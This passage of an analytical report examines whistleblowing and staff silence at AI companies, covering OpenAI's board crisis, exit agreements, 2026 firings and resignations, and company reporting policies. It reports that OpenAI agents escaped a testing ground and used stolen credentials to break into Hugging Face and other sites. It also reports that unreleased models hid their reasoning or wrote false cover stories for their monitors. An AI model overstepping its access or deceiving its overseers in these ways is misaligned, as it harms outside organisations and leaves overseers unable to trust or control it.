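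Toner's account of the letter is less flattering. She says some employees were about to make a lot of money by selling shares, some loved their teams, and others had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid to be seen opposing him. The frightened employees would fit Kuran's model of preference falsification. The forum post accepts that such motives played some part but says Toner hasn't shown that they explain most of the support. It counts the letter as modest evidence against the board's decision.

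Most of the staff probably had no evidence to add about what Altman told his directors, so the letter could not have gathered much even if everyone who signed it was sincere. A secret ballot would have revealed more if it had asked separately whether Altman should return and whether employees believed what he told them.

Murati might have changed the outcome by telling staff what she had told the directors. As in Granovetter's crowd, one person's choice could decide how many others joined. Other people with doubts might have declined to sign, though nobody can know how many. According to Toner, Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, although her own support would have done much to legitimize it. Toner testified that Murati was watching the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind." The directors had not prepared for a contest,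 and Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

### WilmerHale's review

In December 2023 two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the board crisis. The firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board had stated its reasons accurately and had acted within its discretion. The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, and not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to their concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal." The new board then expressed full confidence in him and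 set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors.

The summary does not address whether the directors were right to stop trusting Altman. "Did not mandate removal" means only that the board was not obliged to dismiss him. The summary also does not contradict the testimony about the safety review, because the directors could have lost trust in what Altman told them about safety without thinking any particular product was dangerous. Toner and McCauley complained in The Economist that OpenAI gave few specifics and withheld the report from employees and the public. The forum post replies that companies rarely publish internal investigations, and that the old board was just as vague about its own reasons.

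### Earned pay as the price of criticism

Employees who left OpenAI before mid-2024 could lose pay they had already earned if they criticized the company. Part of their pay was equity, a stake in the company's future profits that vested, or became theirs, as they worked. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release containing a non-disparagement agreement with no end date. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then criticized the company, could lose all their vested equity. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. OpenAI could exclude former employees from the occasional sales where they could sell their equity for cash, so even people who kept it might have been unable to sell it.

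Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement. He risked losing about $2 million in vested equity, 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers.

This kind of threat differs from the risks in the worked example, where the engineer loses only if the concern proves unfounded. A former employee could lose the equity even if the criticism was correct. If speaking brings a certain loss of k on top of the other gains and losses, it is worth

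30p − 10(1 − p) − k

and the threshold for speaking becomes (10 + k)/40. A certain loss of 10 raises it from 25% to 50%. At 30 it reaches 100%, and even someone with proof gains nothing by speaking. Kokotajlo's refusal therefore can't be explained by personal gain alone, and a company can't count on many employees making the same choice.

The day after the first report, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that bore his signature and gave OpenAI broad power to take back equity. Altman may have signed them without reading them closely. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, unless those terms were mutual. Even if OpenAI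 never took back any equity, the threat could still keep former employees quiet, because they could not test it without risking the money.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who had regretted agreeing to so much confidentiality over FTX, wrote that Anthropic had asked some employees to sign such agreements and keep them secret. He said he knew this from private information he couldn't share. In July Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the forum LessWrong that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since June 1. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce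 the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

A person who turns down severance is no poorer than before, but OpenAI's agreement put at risk pay that people had already earned, which is much stronger pressure. The secrecy was similar at both companies, because Anthropic conceded that some of its agreements had not made clear whether people could mention them. An outsider who noticed that former employees never criticized either company could not tell whether they were satisfied or had signed such an agreement.

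### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name, including five who had left OpenAI: Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Ziegler and Carroll Wainwright. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

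Because ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, the letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate by withholding vested pay.
- They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
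- They would support a culture of open criticism and let people raise concerns publicly, provided that they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who shared confidential information about risks publicly after other processes had failed.

The first principle would have ended OpenAI's exit terms. The second would have given its executives a way to raise concerns in 2022 that did not depend on who was friendly with Altman. The principles also cover worries that fall short of an accusation. Nanda said publicly that he had signed even though there was nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers. But the letter left open the hardest judgment, whether the other processes have failed, on which a company and an employee may disagree.

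In July The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up rewards that the law offers whistleblowers. They also alleged that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make these disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

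The SEC doesn't regulate AI safety, but it prohibits impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to it. The complaint could therefore rest on the wording of contracts, without proof that an AI model was dangerous. Such a complaint is much easier to justify than one about a pattern of small lies, which may be why the agreements led to a formal complaint so quickly. A regulator could strike down every such agreement without learning anything about the concerns they had kept people from raising.

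### How many concerns went unvoiced

AIWI repeats an estimate from LessWrong that the agreements bound more than 500 former OpenAI employees. Some of them must have had nothing critical to say. The public record would have looked much the same whether the agreements kept 5% of them (about 25 people) or 40% (about 200) from voicing a serious concern.

OpenAI's release of former employees from their non-disparagement agreements was a test of whether money had been the main obstacle to criticism. If it had, criticism should have increased afterwards. AIWI has since found sixteen cases, six of them at OpenAI, in which insiders at AI and other large technology companies raised concerns anonymously through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. The test is rough, because the industry had also grown and attracted more reporters, and former employees still had careers and friendships to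 protect. AIWI chose its cases from public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate them.

AIWI's cases also can't show how often people try internal channels and give up. In all six of its cases with named whistleblowers, the person raised the concern internally before going public. Anyone who raised a concern internally and then dropped it, or never raised it at all, would not be on the list. If Sutskever had waited another year for a friendlier board and then left quietly, his doubts might never have come out. To count such cases, someone would have to ask departing employees in confidence what they had kept to themselves.

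## Resignations, open letters and firings at AI companies in 2026

Thirteen people signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024, six of them anonymously. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a joint letter asking for ways to slow AI development. That autumn a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, more than two dozen sources described their fears to a reporter, and OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over what they had told outsiders. Most of the public warnings were about the danger of AI in general, and specific facts about what had gone wrong at a company came more often from outside the company than from inside it.

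### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods, had escaped from a testing ground. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, to get information they needed for a task. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two other supporters of AI whistleblowers point out that OpenAI disclosed this only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

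Other incidents took longer to become public. OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, the company knew for months before independent researchers revealed it, though Koch says it knew for weeks. Further incidents involved an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. By the start of October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organizations to "misaligned agent activity." Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

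Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives sent Altman on October 29, citing The New York Times. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, adds that OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Representative Greg Casar, who also led the October letter.

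If the account is right, these two employees told people who could act, and those people decided that speed mattered more. On that account, neither fear nor a lack of evidence kept the employees quiet. More protection for whistleblowers would have helped only if it had also given them someone else to tell.

In late October, OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the breach, raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead. This is some evidence that better monitoring would have been worth the delay. But a breach is easier to detect once people know what it looked like, and a fair test would also count how many harmless runs set off the monitors. The public knows about this warning, like those about FTX, only because a disaster followed.

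### Three researchers lose their jobs

After the breach, OpenAI gave METR and another AI safety organization, Redwood Research, six days to examine what had happened. Their report helped show the scale of the attack, though they called the investigation "brief." Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the work. Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and on a commitment among several companies to keep AI reasoning open to human monitoring. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team. According to a letter the three later wrote, she coined the word "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

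On September 1, the news site The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. Astra reportedly used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that the company's security team called three safety researchers into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team reportedly found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. OpenAI dismissed all three on October 1.

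OpenAI said it fired the three employees because they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called this a significant breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It also told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

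The researchers give three different accounts of what OpenAI told them:

- Korbak says the company told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.
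- Wang says the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had once needed the inbox for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove her access but it never did. According to Koch, she says she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

On October 8 the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information or doing anything improper with METR. They urged the company to keep its most advanced models open to monitoring, bring in outside safety auditors as it had promised, and protect open discussion. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify restricting METR or ending work with it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes their complaint that such abrupt firings "are chilling the open culture OpenAI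 has prized in the past."

OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo that an unnamed research leader had reportedly sent to staff the day before the three went public. The memo expressed strong agreement with their recommendations and included the sentence, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

### What is agreed and what is disputed

Both sides agree that Korbak's job involved talking to METR, that Wang had access to an executive's inbox, and that OpenAI should keep working with outside evaluators. They disagree about whether any of the three shared confidential information with someone who wasn't entitled to it, and whether that was the real reason for firing them. Balesni calls the stated reason a pretext.

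Nobody has publicly identified the information in question. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing on details of its model designs. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. In their October 29 letter, the House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them.

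The disappearing messages are weaker evidence of leaking than they look. Suppose that 10% of the people OpenAI investigates have leaked something. Suppose also that 90% of the leakers use disappearing messages, as do half of the innocent people, because they like privacy. Finding such messages raises the chance that someone leaked from 10% to 17%. An innocent person also can't show the messages to an investigator once they are gone. Sutskever used a disappearing email to keep his memo about Altman from leaking, and a researcher who wants to talk frankly about safety has similar reasons for caution.

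OpenAI also had reason to worry about leaks. Weeks earlier, a man accused of bugging an executive meeting room at the company was under arrest. The design of a leading model is worth a great deal to competitors, and a safety researcher can leak it as easily as anyone else. Charlie Bullock, who works on US policy at the research group LawAI, said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organizations, and that there probably shouldn't be one.

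It is also possible that the three broke the rules but OpenAI would have overlooked the same conduct in someone less troublesome. If many employees use personal phones for work or still have access to an old inbox, a company that searches hard enough can find a violation by almost anyone. The best test would be to check how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. Only OpenAI has those records, but a neutral reviewer could quickly check some of the story. For instance, a dated request to the IT department would support Wang's account.

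Two earlier cases raised similar questions. In April 2024 OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Early in 2026 it fired a safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said she had discriminated against a male coworker, and she called the allegation "absolutely false." These cases make it reasonable to ask for an outside review, but they don't prove a pattern, because journalists are far more likely to report the firing of a safety researcher than the firing of a salesperson for the same offense.

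### Why other employees may become more cautious

The firings can discourage other people at OpenAI from speaking even if the company was entirely in the right, because people decide whether to speak based on what they think might happen to them.

In the worked example, an engineer who loses 10 from a false alarm and gains 30 from being right has a threshold of 25%, meaning that speaking is worthwhile if the concern is more than 25% likely to be right. Suppose the engineer would lose 60 by being fired, and thinks there is an even chance that OpenAI fired the three on a pretext. If the engineer also thinks a company that does this would fire one in five people who raise concerns, speaking carries a 10% chance of dismissal. That is an average loss of 6 whether or not the concern is right, which raises the threshold to 40%.

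If the engineer learned exactly which rules the three had broken, and then saw only a 10% chance that those violations were a pretext, the threshold would fall back to 28%. So if the company has a good explanation, it could undo most of the damage by giving it. Protecting the privacy of the people it dismissed and the secrecy of whatever they shared are respectable reasons not to do so in public. An independent reviewer could see the evidence and publish only a conclusion, although employees would have to trust the reviewer.

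Vague rules have a similar effect. If people who deal with METR can't tell what Korbak did wrong, they don't know which conversations are allowed, and their safest course is to say less to METR about everything, including things OpenAI wants METR to know. Extra caution is useful if it prevents leaks of model designs, but harmful if it also keeps evaluators from hearing about a failed test.

The evidence that this happened at OpenAI is thin. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the three as writing that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak," but the three had left the company and were arguing their own case. An anonymous survey asking employees what they would now be willing to tell an evaluator would be better evidence, especially if there were answers from before October to compare.

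### Pacing the Frontier

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It appeared after the Hugging Face breach, and by September more than 1,300 people had signed it, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

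Signing probably carried little personal risk. A company can hardly fire hundreds of its researchers for signing the same letter, and this one asked a government to act instead of accusing an employer. In Granovetter's model, people join in this way, with each signature making the next one safer. The 2024 Right to Warn letter was riskier to sign because it accused companies of silencing their staff, so the far larger number of signatures on this letter doesn't show that AI employees had become that much braver.

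The letter specifically asked for tools to slow AI down, but a regulator couldn't learn from it which company ran which test badly. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* had similarly observed that the signers of the 2024 letter called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. A joint letter tends to lose details because all the signers have to agree to the text, and most have no firsthand knowledge of any particular incident.

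After the letter, according to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done, partly in response to the growing concern. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about pacing frontier AI development. But OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, and that the training started on August 28, a month after the letter. The letter may have made it easier for executives to talk about slowing down. It is harder to credit with the pauses, because a company whose agents had just broken into another company had reason to stop and investigate anyway.

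The term Wang coined became the title of a letter that more than a thousand people signed, and executives took it up, yet she lost her job. This fits OpenAI's claim that it did not fire her for her views, since those views had become respectable. It would also fit if OpenAI tolerates general opinions about AI but not close contact with outsiders who can examine its work.

### Resigning in public

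Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 7. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote in a long post that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" and that neither of his employers was acting responsibly. He said that people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" on the theory that any rival who won would be less careful. CBS News reported that he later stood by his warning in testimony.

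Coxon gave up his job and perhaps a good deal of money, since Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. This sacrifice makes his sincerity hard to doubt, although sincere people can be wrong about how dangerous a technology is. An outsider may learn more about how strongly people feel from one resignation like this than from hundreds of signatures by people who gave up little by signing.

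His warning was still mostly general. He described the attitudes of two workforces and both companies' incentives, which outsiders can't easily check. An OpenAI researcher who had resigned in February gave a narrower reason, that advertising in ChatGPT could be used to manipulate users. Anyone can test this claim by looking at the advertisements.

Two people who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to ensure that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would do what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

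Hubinger's estimate is the kind of hard-to-justify concern that people are expected to keep to themselves, yet he stated it under his own name while employed by the company it concerned. He had unusual protection because similar opinions were common in his field. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers found that the typical respondent put a 10% chance on humanity losing control of advanced AI with similarly terrible results. If Marks is right, Hubinger's bosses are also worried. An engineer who said there was a 10% chance that a named executive had lied about a safety test would have much less protection.

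David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026), and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when needed. Robinson's judgment deserves more weight than most because he would have seen what went into the reports. But "broken" is a conclusion, and a regulator would learn more from one example of something a report should have included.

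Coxon's resignation got lawmakers' attention. Five days later, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, and called "employee-like access" "a great idea." NPR presents his announcement as a response to safety concerns in general. The resignation may have hastened it, but the hacks and the July letter also added pressure for such a move, so nobody can tell how much difference the resignation made.

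### Talking to a reporter

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), relied on more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

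Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. Several said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

The sources risk little by talking to Axios as long as they stay anonymous, but they could lose their jobs if their employers identify them. OpenAI had shown in the October firings that it was willing to ask for people's phones. The sources talked anyway, which is some evidence that the firings had not silenced everyone. But the firings may also have made people who might once have spoken under their own names willing to speak only anonymously.

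These warnings were more specific than the July letter or Coxon's post because they described how unreleased models behaved. But the report doesn't say which model wrote a false account of its reasoning, in which test, or how often. Those details would let an evaluator check the claim, but they might also let a company work out who had talked.

Two dozen sources may have far fewer than two dozen independent pieces of evidence, since colleagues often see the same test results. They also can't establish how many employees agree with them, because worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter about safety. A confidential poll of all research staff could show how many agree.

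Neither company denied the substance. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security. Mills also quotes Altman praising a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, but that was already public, so the Axios report can't have prompted it.

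### Whether worried staff should leave

On October 8, the day the three researchers published their letter, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). Coxon had asked other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or to call for different conditions, which some could do without resigning.

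One argument for leaving is that skilled people speed up the work they are worried about, even if they voice their worries to colleagues. Another is that their presence lends a company credibility it may not deserve. The two employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach stayed and used the proper channel, but their warnings made no apparent difference. People who stay also have a financial reason to believe they are doing good there, especially at a company about to go public.

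The argument for staying is that some warnings and investigations depend on people inside the company. Outsiders could learn that OpenAI executives had heard a warning about monitoring only because someone there had given one. Korbak could help METR investigate the breach only because he worked at OpenAI. People who leave keep their knowledge, but it goes out of date within months, and they can't see the next model. FTX is a discouraging precedent, because after half of Alameda's staff walked out in 2018, the people who most distrusted Bankman-Fried were no longer there to see what he did with customers' money.

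Whether worried employees should resign may depend on whether one leaves or many do. Suppose that ten worried employees each have a 20% chance of noticing and reporting a dangerous mistake. The chance that at least one of them does is 89%. If one employee leaves, it drops only to 87%, but if all ten follow Bengio's advice and leave, it falls to zero. But a mass departure might also slow the company down or force it to change, which a single resignation almost never does.

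The effect of leaving also depends on the job. Coxon researched how to train models, so his departure took some effort away from building them, while Balesni's took effort away from keeping models open to monitoring. Someone in Balesni's position has a good case for staying as long as managers act on warnings, and a weaker one once they stop. To judge well whether they have stopped, a person needs a record of what they reported and what happened next.

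### Loud about AI, quiet about employers

AI employees may be more outspoken about the general danger of AI than workers in any other industry are about the dangers of theirs. More than a thousand of them have signed a letter, and one of Anthropic's team leaders publicly puts the chance of human extinction at one in ten.

They have been much quieter about particular events. OpenAI reportedly knew for weeks or months that its agents had taken over a German wiki, but independent researchers revealed it. Hugging Face announced its own breach. The warning about poor monitoring became public only after the harm occurred. The article about Astra is an exception if an insider was the source. OpenAI responded to it by searching for the leaker.

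The models of silence predict this difference. Saying that AI could kill everyone reveals no secret, and many respected colleagues say it too. A statement about what happened in a recent test may break a confidentiality agreement, and only a handful of people could have made it. It can also be proven wrong within days, whereas nobody will be able to check Hubinger's estimate for years.

However, employees who said nothing publicly may still have raised concerns at work. A responsible employee would usually report a security problem to a manager first. Dozens of people at OpenAI may have objected to the delay over the wiki. Outsiders see only the warnings that become public, and those are likely to be either too general to be secret or serious enough for someone to risk their job.

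Employees need to be able to take the useful concerns in between, such as a monitor someone switched off or a test a team skipped, to someone who can check them without publishing them. An outside evaluator with the access Altman endorsed in September could do this. But employees would have to talk to the evaluator freely, and the man who did that job during the Hugging Face investigation says OpenAI fired him for how he did it.

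## What AI companies' policies and the law protect, and what staff know of them

Under OpenAI's reporting policy, employees are free to take concerns to regulators, law enforcement and Congress. The policy doesn't name evaluators such as METR, though talking to METR was part of Korbak's job. An employee's protection therefore depends on whom they tell, as well as on what the concern is about and where they work. Many employees of AI companies don't seem to know these rules.

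### What staff know

In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a firm the US State Department had hired to study AI risks, reported on conversations with more than 200 people, including employees of leading AI companies. Some of these employees privately worried about how their executives made decisions on safety. The conversations weren't a survey, so they can't show how common that worry was.

AIWI has since surveyed staff about reporting. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. AIWI sent a separate survey link for each company through its own network, then invited other insiders to take part. It collected no names or contact details.

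According to Koch, 55% of respondents did not know that their company had a whistleblowing policy or where to find it, although the company claimed to have one. The vast majority had received no training on the policy, and some were unsure whether they were allowed to go to the board. More than 90% could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers. None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

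About half of the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge risks. In Koch's paraphrase, one respondent found it hard to tell appropriate concerns from inappropriate ones and feared turning minor issues into major crises. Detert and Edmondson found that employees in ordinary companies similarly believed they needed solid data before raising a problem. The doubt may be reasonable at an AI company, since experts also disagree about which model behavior is dangerous. But an employee who can't judge a risk has good reason to ask someone who can, which is difficult without knowing whom to ask.

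Even asking about a company's policies can seem risky to staff. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the page for its campaign to get companies to publish their policies, quotes an insider who knew little about the company's procedures and wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly." Another expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." A former insider said that managers would automatically learn who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. If so, that would discourage the people who most needed the training from taking it.

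These percentages are rough. Koch thinks only a few thousand people worldwide can see the most serious problems, so any survey of them will probably be small. With 20 respondents, a result of 55% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and with 100 it would still be about 10.

A larger sample would not remove the bias in who responds. People who trust their company's channels have little reason to answer a whistleblower group's survey, so the results would overstate staff distrust. But people interested enough to respond may know more about the policies than their colleagues, in which case the results understate ignorance of them. AIWI also has a stake in the answer because it campaigns for better policies. The survey is good evidence that some insiders don't know how to report a concern, but not that 55% of all staff don't.

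AIWI later designed a second survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to screen out impostors while keeping respondents anonymous. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which protects them but makes it hard to learn which company has explained its policy best, though AIWI doesn't intend to compare companies.

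### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and expanded it from three pages to thirteen in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower one in December 2025. Outsiders know of the other companies' rules mostly from codes of conduct and from answers to surveys by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

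| Company | Who may report | Main subjects | Who receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees, interns, contractors and others who work for it | Misconduct; any good-faith concern about AI safety | Managers, HR, Legal, Compliance or a hotline |
| Anthropic | Employees, board members and apparently research partners | Breaches of its safety framework | The officer responsible for the framework |
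| Google DeepMind | Employees and the extended workforce | Breaches of law, the code of conduct and the safety framework; other safety concerns | Several channels, including the board |
| Meta | People covered by a policy it has not published | Breaches of its code; AI rules still in preparation in mid-2026 | Under the planned AI rules, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk |
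| xAI | Employees | Breaches of law | Managers, Legal or HR |

All five companies have told the public or the institute that people can report anonymously, and all accept good-faith reports without proof. None publishes what happens to the reports.

In its policy, OpenAI (2026) treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy, or endangering health and safety at work. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm someone, and the examples include poor monitoring and gaps in testing. Someone raising a safety concern needs only a reasonable belief that it deserves more attention, a low standard that suits people with weak evidence.

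Misconduct allegations and safety concerns also lead to different procedures at OpenAI. If someone makes a credible allegation of misconduct, an investigator collects documents and interviews people. If someone reports a safety concern, the Compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may then take the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, but OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. The team may also conclude that the concern is about a business decision that the right people have already made. The two employees who reportedly warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach could have received that answer, because the executives had heard their warnings and chosen to move quickly.

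OpenAI promises to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days. It may also check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after some investigations. Its definition of retaliation includes deliberately isolating someone, the kind of slow exclusion that Milliken's interviewees feared. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management," and a manager could describe a good deal of retaliation that way.

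The policy's list of misconduct includes "improper system access" and the unauthorized use of alternative communication channels. OpenAI had therefore warned staff in general terms about such conduct almost nine months before it fired the three safety researchers. The list doesn't show whether any of them did these things.

Anthropic's policy is narrower, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing the risks of increasingly capable models, and leaves other misconduct to unpublished policies. Reports went to the responsible scaling officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to the president if they concerned that officer. Anthropic also promised to monitor how well the system works, which AIWI considers a first among frontier AI companies.

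An employee may not be able to enforce any of these promises in court. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains that an internal policy creates legal rights only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't take them away. American technology companies normally reserve the right to dismiss people at will. AIWI judged that OpenAI's new policy at least partly addressed eight of its thirteen criticisms of the old one, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before seeing them. Employees who disagree with the outcome still can't appeal under the new policy.

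### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, each worth up to 10 points. The criteria fall into five groups: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, governance of the whistleblowing system, and rules specific to AI safety. The institute had published two earlier sets of scores. The first, in *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), gave ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems, a score of 8.35.

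| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In summer 2026 Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero.

The Future of Life Institute gives companies no points where it lacks information, so a company can raise its score by disclosing rules it already had. Meta's score more than doubled between the last two editions, and the later one drew on Meta's answers to the institute's survey. Meta's mark for staff training rose from 0 in winter to 10. Meta may have started training staff in between, or it may have been doing so all along without the institute knowing.

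The small differences between the top scores mean little. In 2026 the institute gave OpenAI 0 out of 10 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI promises this in its policy, through its hotline, and the institute had given it full marks in the previous edition. Changing that score to 10 would raise OpenAI's average from 5.4 to 5.6, level with Google DeepMind. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI found no commitment to one in the policy. An employee who distrusts an executive would want to find out whether that channel exists before reporting.

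A company with good rules can also treat its critics harshly. Meta has used an arbitration ruling to stop a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The institute says this undermines Meta's reasonable scores. The institute collected its evidence before OpenAI fired the three safety researchers, so the 2026 scores don't reflect that dispute either.

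All nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their whistleblowing systems work. AIWI wants them to publish how many reports they receive, what share are anonymous and how many people leave after reporting. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The institute suggests another test, an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

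### What the law covers

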